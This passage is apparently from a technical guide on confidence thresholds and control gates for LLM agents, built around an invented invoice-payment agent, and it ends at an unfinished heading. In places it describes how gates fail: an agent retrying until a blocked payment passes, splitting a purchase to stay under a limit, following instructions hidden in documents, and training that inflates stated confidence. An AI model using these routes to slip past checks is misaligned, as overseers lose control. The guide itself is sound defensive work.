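In this invented example, the company uses 0.99. At 0.98, 1.1% of the released payments were wrong, well below the target, but 450 payments are too few to rule out a true rate of 2%. The company can't move on to 0.95 after this failure, because the fixed order keeps the overall chance of a wrong conclusion at 5%.

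Kotte used this kind of search on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the most successful of three statistical tests certified a threshold in only 80. The models were open ones with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and their error rates often exceeded the target before any filtering. The tests should certify thresholds more often for stronger models. Thresholds picked without a formal test exceeded the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

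### What the guarantees cover

| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | The chance that the reported set misses the truth, or that a filtered answer contains a false claim | New cases and possible calibration sets |
| Conformal risk control | The average loss | New cases and possible calibration sets |
| Learn then Test | The average loss or error rate at the chosen threshold | New cases only, with a small chance (such as 5%) that the limit fails |

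Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a company has only one set, which may be unlucky. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With so few cases, a company that aims for 90% can easily get 80%. Because the guarantee is only an average, conformal prediction also needs less data than the calculation above. A company can use it to guarantee an average failure rate of 0.2% with 499 calibration cases, whereas 95% confidence in that rate requires about 1,500.

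Like calibrated scores, these guarantees apply to the average and not to any single payment, so a subgroup can have a much higher error rate than the average. Suppose 900 domestic payments have a 2% error rate and 100 foreign ones have a 32% error rate. The overall rate is 5%, so a gate with a 5% target would meet it even though nearly a third of the foreign payments were wrong. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee for claim removal to chosen subgroups. The company has to name the subgroups and have enough labelled cases in each.

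The guarantees also depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that claim removal could miss its target when the calibration claims came from a different model. Every guarantee is also relative to the labels. If an LLM labeled the calibration claims, a 95% target means that the LLM would approve about 95% of the answers.

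### The cost in lost answers

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how much of an answer is lost when a filter removes claims. Their system searched for documents up to three times, using earlier results to refine later searches, and then wrote an answer. At a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with between 55.6% and 76.0% before filtering, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

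Many of the successes were empty answers, which count as fully supported because they contain nothing false. The table separates these out for GPT-4o-mini.

| Questions | Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with text left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
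| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

On the trivia questions, the stricter target gave readers fewer but better answers. On the search queries, it removed most of the answers and hardly improved the rest, so a reader who got an answer at the 95% target still had more than a one-in-four chance of seeing an unsupported claim. A likely reason is that the score measured how similar each claim was to the retrieved documents and how similar those documents were to the question, and a false claim can be very similar to a relevant document.

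The test used only 60 questions per dataset, half of them for calibration. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the method has to use the highest of the 30 safe thresholds, so a single bad answer determines how much text is deleted. More calibration answers would probably reduce the amount of deleted text, but they wouldn't fix a score that ranks claims badly.

Chen and colleagues also found that high targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. They recommend reporting how many answers keep any text and how many still contain enough to answer the question. Larger LLMs didn't consistently score claims better. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed LLMs while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

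*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for answers about images, has a more lenient goal. It limits the expected share of false claims among those kept, so one false claim among 20 counts as a small loss rather than a complete failure. It also counts an empty answer as having no risk, so its error rate needs to be read together with the amount of text kept.

Deleting claims can cause a different problem in an argument or calculation, where later steps depend on earlier ones. If the software deletes "the order was for 40 chairs" but keeps "so the total is £5,000", the reader can't check the total. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by accounting for which steps depend on which. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this assumes the true dependencies are known, and in practice they often aren't.

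Making a claim vaguer can preserve more information than deleting it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites evidence that, in long answers, less specific wording can work better than deletion. The note on the supplier could say that the firm has been in business for more than 20 years, which is true in 2026 whether it opened in 1998 or 2003.

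## How thresholds fail in use

The guarantees in the previous section hold only while new cases resemble the old ones. In use, the cases change, and developers also change the models. Some thresholds fail even before anything changes, because the confidence scores barely differ from one answer to the next.

### Scores that barely vary

In score collapse, nearly all outputs share a few scores. Suppose the payment agent gives 950 of 1,000 invoices a score of 98% and the other 50 a score of 95%. The company wants a clerk to review the riskiest 200, but any threshold would send the clerk none, 50 or all 1,000.

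Alves and Vermeersch compared eight confidence scores on 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. One score was the confidence the model stated when asked. It took only 8 different values, and almost all the answers got the same one. Its calibration error was just 0.07, because the values clustered near the model's average accuracy. But at every threshold, fewer than 90% of the released answers were right, so this score released nothing at the 90% target in the previous section.

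The table shows all eight scores at a 95% target. The last column comes from a later test on six other datasets.

| Score | Calibration error (ECE) | Released, original datasets | Released, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text-based (random forest) | 0.30 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Text-based (XGBoost) | 0.27 | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| Text-based (linear) | 0.23 | 9.0% | 0.4% |
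| Token probability | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0% |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |

The three best-calibrated scores released almost no answers, while the probe released most answers despite a calibration error three times as large. Rescaling cut the probe's error from 0.22 to 0.006.

Stated confidence took few values and ranked answers barely better than chance, so more values alone would not have fixed it. Laya, a model built to output probabilities instead of text, spread its scores over a continuous range and still released only 0.2% of answers at the 95% target, because too many of its highest-scoring answers were wrong.

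Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and they designed the winning probe. Their code isn't public. The model is very small by current standards and judged its own answers. A larger model's stated confidence might be more useful, and it might judge answers better. About 98% of the answers came from SQuAD, the passage-based dataset. The other dataset contributed only 164, too few to rank the methods.

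### The same gate on new questions

Alves and Vermeersch then tested the probe, without retraining it, on 8,724 questions from six datasets it had not been trained on, covering subjects from biomedicine to film plots. The probe still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, down from 0.88.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the share of released answers that were right fell from 95% to 88%, so the error rate more than doubled. Accuracy also varied between datasets. Of the released answers, 94% were right on questions about simple facts, such as when an event took place, but only 75% were right on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. On textbook questions, the gate released only 21% of the correct answers.

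A company that noticed the drop could choose a stricter threshold. Alves and Vermeersch tried this and got back to 95% accuracy, but the gate then released only 20.7% of the answers, a third of its earlier coverage. This is a best case, because they chose and tested the new threshold on the same answers.

Part of the loss came from harder questions. The model got 65% of the new ones right, compared with 81% of the old ones. By the formula in the previous section, coverage would have fallen even with perfect confidence scores, but only from 85% to 68%. The actual coverage was 20.7%, which means that the probe gave many wrong answers high scores. All six new datasets still included a passage containing the answer, so moving from SQuAD to invoices would be a bigger change than any in this test.

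### Six large models and a room of documents

Current models also produce clustered scores. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez of Toryx created a set of synthetic finance and insurance documents and 41 questions about them. To answer whether a fund's rules allow it to add to a holding, for example, a model must find the version of the rules in force, the relevant clause and the fund's current value. Six models answered each question three times and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had only the documents they needed in the clean condition, but had to search the full collection in the buried condition.

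In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, but 21 of them (17.1%) were marked wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated all 122 of its scored answers at 90 or above, and 14.8% of those were wrong. A confidence threshold of 90 would have stopped none of either model's wrong answers.

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did better at separating correct answers from errors. A threshold of 90 would have released 97 of its 123 clean answers, and 94.8% of those were right. It would have stopped 8 of the 13 errors but also held back 18 correct answers.

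The next table applies a threshold of 90 to the buried condition, using Sánchez's published confidence bands. The table counts any answer without a numeric score as held by the gate.

| Model | All answers right | Released | Released answers right | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 118 of 123 | 81.4% | 4 of 26 |
| Fable 5 | 77.9% | 81 of 122 | 88.9% | 18 of 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.5% | 85 of 123 | 91.8% | 17 of 24 |
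| Qwen3.8-Max | 74.0% | 76 of 123 | 93.4% | 27 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 103 of 123 | 79.6% | 19 of 40 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 74.0% | 101 of 123 | 78.2% | 10 of 32 |

Qwen3.8-Max was right less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have been much safer behind this gate. A company that picks a model by its accuracy could therefore release worse answers. A threshold can also weaken when the questions stay the same and only the search gets harder. The error rate among Fable 5's released answers rose from 5.2% to 11.1%, but there were only 5 errors in one condition and 9 in the other, so chance could explain much of the difference.

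For GPT-5.6 Sol, running out of search budget was a better warning of error than the model's confidence. This happened in 25 of the buried cases, about a fifth, and the model had to answer with what it had found. Only 44% of those answers were right, compared with 88% of the rest. Holding all 25 would have stopped 14 of the 26 errors. The same rule would work less well for Fable 5, which ran out of budget more than half the time and was still right in 72% of those cases.

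The grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because it accepted only the expected wording or a listed alternative. For example, it could reject "$8.4M" when the key said "$8.4 million". Adding such equivalents changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right across the six models. Sánchez also reviewed 84 answers without knowing which model had written them, and found two defective questions. The answer key for a third question required a detail nobody had asked for. The true error rate for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be lower than 17.1%. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers with a numeric score were rated 80 or above, but a provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%.

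None of this changes the 123 confidence ratings. All of them were 90 or higher, so a threshold of 90 would have released every answer, whatever the true error rate. A threshold of 99 might have held back some answers, but the published results group all ratings from 90 to 100 together, so this can't be checked. The test is also small, with 41 questions from one author.

### Errors across many steps

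An agent that pays an invoice may take 20 steps, including reading the file, finding the order and filling in the payment form. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. For 50 steps, it is about 36%. For all 20 steps to be right 98% of the time, each would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent, because each step builds on the agent's earlier work. If the agent opens the wrong supplier's file at step 2, many later steps will be wrong too. Lin and colleagues show that, for this reason, calibrated scores for single steps don't combine into a calibrated score for the task. The table shows an invented batch of 100 tasks with 20 steps each. In every row, 40 of the 2,000 steps are wrong, so a score of 98% for each step is perfectly calibrated.

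| Where the 40 wrong steps fall | Tasks with every step right |
|---|---|
| All in the same two tasks | 98 |
| Independently | About 67 |
| One each in 40 different tasks | 60 |

A company can't learn which row it is in from a gate that checks each step against a threshold. It needs records of whole tasks with known outcomes. A wrong step also doesn't always ruin the task, because the agent may notice that it opened the wrong file and go back.

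Lin and colleagues also sorted 120 papers on uncertainty in LLMs and agents by what the uncertainty is about, how the researchers estimated it, and where in the agent's work it arises, such as planning, using tools, searching, remembering or working with other agents. Almost none of the papers from before 2024 dealt with agents. For a payment agent, a doubtful reading of the invoice and old data from a bank service both make the payment less reliable, but the company would fix them in different places. A single score at the end doesn't show which problem occurred, and it comes too late if the agent has already sent the money.

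The survey proposes measuring calibration at several checkpoints during a task. In tests with four models, combining the results from all checkpoints into one figure hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

### Teaching an agent to predict its own failure

Instead of combining scores for each step, a developer can train the agent to estimate whether the whole task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It worked in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text games) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). At each step, the agent wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed. Once the outcome was known, training rewarded every step in the attempt for stating a confidence close to it:

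reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the confidence, between 0 and 1, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so it favours honest confidence.

On recorded attempts, the training raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. An attempt that is still going after many steps has probably gone wrong, and a formula can detect that without any insight into the task. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and length, the trained confidence still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, so it contained some information beyond those two measures.

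Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

A better test of a confidence threshold is whether attempts with high confidence are more likely to succeed. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% came from successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% after it. The agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts overall, so confidence would help someone decide which tasks to look at first. It would be far too unreliable for releasing payments, because at least a third of the most confident steps still came from attempts that failed.

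The agent improved mainly at recognising which tasks were too hard for it. Training did not make it better at telling successful attempts at the same ALFWorld task from failed ones, although in TextWorld there was some improvement in the first few steps. A company could use such a score to send difficult types of invoice to a clerk, but it would be less useful for catching an occasional mistake on an easy invoice. These results come from a small model in simple environments, with one training run for each version of the reward in ALFWorld, so stronger agents may do better.

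### Fabricated evidence and the decision to act

An agent also decides whether to act, and that decision can change while its stated probability stays almost the same. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. The share rose in half of the 40 cases. The right choice was to decline because nobody can know, but the models could also give a probability or search the web.

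The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of market indicators. Their stated probabilities hardly moved, with the average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. The forecasts were also less accurate than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

In a separate experiment on 24 market events, Aggarwal replaced the figures on the panel with false ones that looked plausible.

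| What the models saw | Gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| A few real figures | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real figures | 37.6% |
| A full panel with false technical indicators | 38.3% |
| A full panel in which every figure was false | 36.8% |

On average, a false panel prompted about as many forecasts as a real one, but models differed widely. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, with their forecast rate rising from 1.4% when given a few real figures to 40.3% when given either the real panel or the completely false one. Three other models nearly always gave a forecast, and four never did, although one of those four mostly produced output that the software couldn't read.

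The models could read the panels. When Aggarwal asked questions that could be answered from the figures, such as whether an indicator was above a certain level, 99.9% of the answers were right. The models could also recognise an unpredictable question if asked to classify it before acting. This instruction cut the rate of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

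A threshold would have helped here. A gate that released only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% would have let through 7.5% of forecasts instead of 54.0%. The finding is a stronger objection to relying on scores for monitoring than to using them as thresholds. A company that tracked only the average stated probability would have seen it change by three points while the agent went from rarely acting to acting in more than half of the cases. The company also needs to count actions, and to detect false figures it needs a source outside the agent, such as the exchange's price records.

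### Training or choosing a system to pass the score

Developers measure a confidence threshold's error rate on outputs that were not produced with the aim of passing it. If passing later becomes the goal, the outputs change and the measured rate no longer applies.

Retries are the simplest way for a threshold to fail in use. Suppose a confidence threshold lets through 10% of wrong payments. An agent proposes to pay a forged invoice, is blocked, then rewrites its explanation and tries again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The threshold is as accurate as before on a single attempt, but it now stops only about a third of such payments. The company can prevent this by limiting retries or by holding the invoice after the first failure.

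A threshold can also lead a company to choose the wrong model. If a company tried the models from Sánchez's clean test and kept the one with the most answers past a threshold of 90, it would choose GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers all passed. It would reject Fable 5, whose released answers were more accurate.

Training applies the same pressure many thousands of times. If the reward depends on the score, the model learns whatever raises the score, which may be better answers or just more confident wording. FactGRPO, described earlier, learned to add true but irrelevant claims this way.

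Training can also make a score less reliable even when nobody was trying to raise it. Hathidara found that before training, token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, predicted success better than stated confidence did. Training concentrated those probabilities, and entropy fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Low entropy was then a misleading sign of success, with an AUROC of 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, both worse than chance. A company that kept its old token-based threshold after such training would tend to release the wrong cases.

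Aggarwal trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unpredictable questions, using 540 examples, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers. On the original 40 share questions, it never gave a forecast. But every answer in the training examples had a confidence of 90% for yes or 10% for no, and the model learned to state numbers near those. With a prompt that left room for reasoning, it stated about 90% confidence on answerable questions and was right 95.8% of the time. With a prompt that allowed only a decision and a number, its average confidence was 84.0%, but it was right 57.2% of the time. A threshold chosen with the first prompt would be much too lenient with the second.

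Aggarwal also caught a target that was set too low. The trained model was to be scored by its share of right actions minus its share of wrong ones, and the score to beat was 42 points. Declining was the right action on the three quarters of test questions that were unpredictable, so a model that declined every question would have scored 50. Developers can catch this kind of fault by working out what a useless system would score before they set a target.

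Neither Hathidara nor Aggarwal trained a model to pass a gate, so their results are only indirect evidence of how much damage that would do. Hathidara's experiment also suggests that rewarding agreement with the real outcome is safer. In WebShop, six reward formulas of this kind gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training on the task alone. A developer who does this should still test the gate on labelled cases not used in training.

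### Monitoring and refitting

Alves and Vermeersch argue that a company can manage these failures by watching for changes in its data and by retraining and recalibrating the score. They also recommend that people review some of the high-confidence answers. Their own test partly supports this, because a new threshold restored accuracy to 95% on the new datasets, though coverage fell to a third of its earlier level.

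A clerk who reviews only the payments below the confidence threshold learns nothing about errors above it, so the clerk also needs to review some high-confidence payments. The company should choose these at random from all the payments that passed the threshold, not just from those slightly above it, which are probably riskier than the rest.

The company also needs to review enough released answers to notice when the gate gets worse. Suppose the gate gets worse, as the probe did, and the error rate among its released answers rises from 5% to 12%. The company reviews 100 released answers and raises an alarm if at least 10 are wrong. It has about a 77% chance of noticing the change, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

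Strict gates are much harder to monitor. If the error rate among released payments rises from 0.2% to 1%, a sample of 100 payments has a 37% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 300 would contain at least one error 95% of the time, but it would also do so 45% of the time at the old rate, so a single error is not enough to show that the rate has risen.

Confidence scores are useful as an early warning because they are available immediately and need no labels, but they can understate a problem. When Sánchez made the evidence harder to find, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average stated confidence fell by about 6 points, while its accuracy fell by almost 18. The model also gave no confidence score in nine answers, all of them wrong, so missing scores are worth tracking too.

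Once the company has found a problem, moving the threshold helps only if the score still ranks answers well. On the new datasets, no threshold on any of the other seven scores could release more than 0.4% of answers at the 95% target. In that situation the company has to retrain the score or replace it. This takes little computing time. Alves and Vermeersch fitted their probe in under two minutes, after one graphics processor had spent about six hours preparing the training and test data. But they also had about 75,000 answers that software could grade against an answer key, and a company has no answer key for its new invoices.

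Each new version of the model also needs its own test, because a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next. Aggarwal trained the same small model six times with the same examples, changing only the random seed. The resulting models declined between 62% and 100% of the unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency prices. The company in the previous section needed 15 months to collect 1,500 payments above its threshold, so if its supplier replaces the model every six months, each version will be replaced before the company can finish testing it.

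## From evidence and uncertainty to allow, hold, escalate or block

A company can combine the agent's score with the results of its look-ups, the loss it would suffer from an error, and its chances of undoing that error, instead of relying on a threshold alone.

### Adding a look-up to a score

Suppose the agent's 98% is well calibrated and the only doubtful claim about an invoice is the bank account. Suppose also that the company has found that Confirmation of Payee returns "no match" for 95% of wrong accounts and 1% of right ones, and "match" for the rest. The company can then update the score with the bank's response, using odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong):

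odds after = odds before × P(response if the account is right) / P(response if it is wrong)

A score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. After a "no match", the odds are 49 × 0.01/0.95, or about 0.52 to 1, which is a 34% chance that the account is right. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. An "unavailable" response leaves the score unchanged, assuming it is equally common for right and wrong accounts.

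| Score | Bank's response | Chance the account is right | Expected loss on £5,000 | Expected loss on £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Match | 99.9% | £5 | £0.05 |
| 98% | Unavailable | 98% | £100 | £1 |
| 98% | No match | 34% | £3,299 | £33 |
| 60% | Match | 96.7% | £163 | £1.63 |
| 60% | Unavailable | 60% | £2,000 | £20 |
| 60% | No match | 1.6% | £4,922 | £49 |

By the cost rule described earlier, a £10 review is worthwhile when the expected loss is above £10. The company should therefore review every £5,000 payment except the one with a high score and a match. It can release a £50 payment that has a match, with either score, or one that has a high score and no response. It should review any payment with a "no match", whatever the amount or score.

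The calculation assumes that the score is calibrated. If payments scored 98% are right only 82% of the time, a £5,000 payment still has an expected loss of about £55 after a match, so the company should review it too. The calculation also assumes that the agent and the bank make independent mistakes, but a fraudster who opens an account in a name very close to the supplier's may fool both.

### Harm and reversibility

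Two errors of the same size can need different treatment if the company can undo only one of them. If the agent enters the wrong amount in a draft payment, a clerk can correct it the next morning. Once the money has reached a fraudster's account, the company may never get it back. So it makes sense to let the agent prepare drafts freely and to place the gate just before the payment is sent.

A delay can make an action easier to reverse. If the company collects approved payments and sends them at 4 p.m., it can cancel a wrong one until then, even if the supplier's warning arrives after approval. Similarly, if the software keeps deleted records for 30 days, the company can restore them during that time.

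A hold makes sense when the company expects more evidence. Escalation sends the payment to someone with the knowledge or authority to decide. Blocking is for payments the company knows are wrong or forbidden.

Here is how a company might treat the invoice. The amount is £5,000 and the agent's limit is £10,000 unless the case states otherwise.

| Invented case | Score | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
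| Every look-up matches | 98% | Allow | The evidence covers every claim, and the score gives no warning |
| Bank account returns "no match" | 98% | Hold, and call the supplier | The response concerns this account, while the score describes an average |
| Every look-up matches | 60% | Escalate | The agent may have noticed something that the look-ups don't cover |
| Every look-up matches, for £50 | 60% | Allow | A review would cost more than it is likely to save |
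| The bank's service times out | 98% | Hold, and try again | The company has no evidence about the account |
| The goods haven't arrived | 98% | Hold | A receipt may arrive tomorrow |
| The database has no such order | 98% | Escalate | Someone may have ordered by phone, or the invoice may be false |
| The ledger shows an earlier payment for this invoice | 98% | Block | The company has already paid |
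| Every look-up matches, for £12,000 | 98% | Escalate | The payment is correct, but the agent may not approve it |
| Every look-up matches | None | Escalate | A missing score may mean that the agent failed partway through |

Averaging the look-up results with the score would hide the most important failure. Suppose the gate counted each match as 1 and each failure as 0, then averaged them with the score. With four matches, one "no match" and a score of 98%, the result would be 0.83, and a threshold of 0.80 would release the payment to the fraudster. The company should instead require the bank account to match for every payment, and use the score only for payments that meet this condition.

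### Failing open and failing closed

A gate fails open if it releases outputs when a check can't run, and fails closed if it stops them. Suppose Confirmation of Payee is unavailable for 20 payments, and 2% of payments go to the wrong account. If each payment is for £5,000, failing open costs £2,000 on average. If a day's delay costs £5 per payment, failing closed costs £100. If each payment is for £50 instead, failing open costs £20 on average, so it is cheaper than failing closed.

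This comparison treats outages as random, but a fraudster can choose a bank that hasn't joined the service, so that the response is "unavailable" every time. If 10% of wrong accounts and 2% of right ones return "unavailable", that response lowers the chance that an account scored at 98% is right to 91%, and raises the expected loss on £5,000 from £100 to £463. A company whose gate fails open should therefore cap the total it will release unchecked, and watch for suppliers whose checks are often unavailable.

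Holding an action when a source is unavailable isn't always safe. A hospital that holds an urgent order for medicine because a supplier register is offline may harm a patient. For urgent orders, a company or hospital needs a second way to check the supplier, such as a phone call to a known number, and someone on duty who can approve them. The agent shouldn't choose whether to proceed or hold, because it would then decide when its own work needs checking.

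### The OWASP requirements

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, has turned several of these ideas into testable requirements in its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). The standard has three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for settings such as critical infrastructure and regulated industries. Most production systems should aim for at least Level 2.

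Section 7.2 of Chapter 7, *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, deals with hallucinations. The table summarises that section from a partly Japanese translation.

| Item | Level | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2.1 | 1 | Estimate how reliable each answer is, for instance with a confidence score or a check against retrieved documents |
| 7.2.2 | 2 | Automatically block an answer, or replace it with a fallback message, if its score is below a set threshold |
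| 7.2.3 | 2 | Log low-confidence answers, with details of the input and output |
| 7.2.4 | 3 | Verify high-risk answers again by an independent method |
| 7.2.5 | 2 | Flag confident factual claims that the system made without first using a relevant checking tool |

The translation dates from March 2026 or earlier, so its wording and numbering may differ from the final version 1.0. OWASP warns that identifiers can change between versions and recommends including the version, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". A contract that cites only "item 7.2.4" could refer to a different requirement after an update.

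Items 7.2.2 and 7.2.3 are only as useful as the confidence score they rely on. In Sánchez's test, a threshold of 90 would have let through most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers. Those answers would also have been missing from the log, because item 7.2.3 treats a hallucination as a low-confidence answer.

Item 7.2.5 fills part of this gap because it uses the system's record of tool calls instead of its confidence. If the agent reports that the supplier's account is correct but never called Confirmation of Payee, the software flags the claim. But an agent could call the tool, ignore a "no match" response and still pass a simple version of this test, so the software should also compare the tool's response with the agent's claim.

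Independent verification comes only at Level 3. Item 7.2.4 accepts methods including grounding in trusted sources, fixed rules, fact-checking tools and agreement with a separately supplied model. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a bank's response about an account, because models from different companies sometimes choose the same wrong answer, as Ding found.

A company that stops at Level 2 still gets some protection against wrong payments, because item 7.4.2, at Level 1, bars high-impact actions without the user's explicit confirmation. Under these items, however, the user might see only the agent's own account of a payment before confirming it.

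A separate chapter on agents includes human approval for high-impact actions, limits on how long an agent can run, and a way to shut it down (Beard, *OWASP AISVS 1.0*). In September 2026, OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

### Rules outside the model

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that instructions in a prompt don't stop an agent from acting, because the agent can ignore or misread them, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document. A rule works more reliably if separate software applies it after the agent proposes an action and before the action happens.

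Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes writing each such rule in seven parts. Applied to the bank account check, they might read:

| Part | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The accounts agent |
| Action | Send a payment |
| What the rule protects | The company's bank account |
| Condition | Confirmation of Payee returned "match" for this account today |
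| Decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise escalate |
| Evidence | The bank's response, with the time |
| Owner | The head of accounts |

Not every policy can take this form. Koch asks whether software can observe what it needs before the action, whether the rule is precise, and whether a later correction would come too late. In his example of a purchasing agent with five requirements, two pass easily: "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and "purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval". The requirement "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" fails because fairness needs judgement, so Koch assigns it to the system's design, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

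The EUR 5,000 limit is a threshold on impact instead of confidence. It depends on the amount, so it works equally well if the agent reports 98% confidence in every payment. But an agent could stay below the limit by splitting a EUR 9,000 purchase into two of EUR 4,500, and a rule that checks one purchase at a time would allow both.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore argue that a rule should take the agent's earlier steps into account. They define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its actions so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. In one of their examples, an agent is allowed to read a customer database and to send email, but sending an email outside the company right after reading the database could leak the data. For the invoice, a similar rule could stop an agent from changing a supplier's bank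 details and then paying that supplier in the same session.

Kaptein and colleagues call these functions deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. But the output is still a probability, and someone has to estimate it and choose an acceptable level. They list this calibration as an open problem. A simple ban, such as "never pay an account changed today", needs no estimate, but it also blocks payments to honest suppliers who have just changed banks.

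A company should also record how uncertain the agent is separately from how much of its work has been checked. Suppose the agent scores a payment at 98%, but the company has checked only two of its five claims. If the software multiplied the score by the share of claims checked, the payment would get 0.39, the same as a fully checked payment that the agent scored at 39%. The first payment needs three more look-ups, while someone needs to find out why the agent scored the second so low.

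Neither design comes with test results. Koch describes his work as a method and a worked example, and Kaptein and colleagues describe theirs as conceptual.

AI models that judge an agent's actions have missed many of the risky ones in tests. Koch cites one test, WebGuard, in which leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. If such a model decided which actions needed a person's approval, more than 40% of the high-risk ones would go ahead without it. Another study, ToolSafe, found that checking each step cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, though about a third still got through. Agents also completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks. Newer models may do better, but a company loses little by requiring approval based on the amount involved or the type of action, which software can read exactly.

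### What the EU AI Act and NIST's framework require

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. An agent that only pays business invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt from this requirement if the law treats it as disproportionate.

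Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Systems must also cope with errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Neither article sets a confidence threshold or requires a look-up in a register, so a provider must work out what is appropriate for its own system.

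These duties don't apply yet. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues gave the start date as August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

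In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. One item, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE 2.6*, calls for regular safety evaluations and a demonstration that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The remaining risk must also be within the organisation's risk tolerance. For the accounts department, this could mean testing what the gate does when Confirmation of Payee is offline or an invoice arrives in a language the company has never tested.

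### What reviewers can catch

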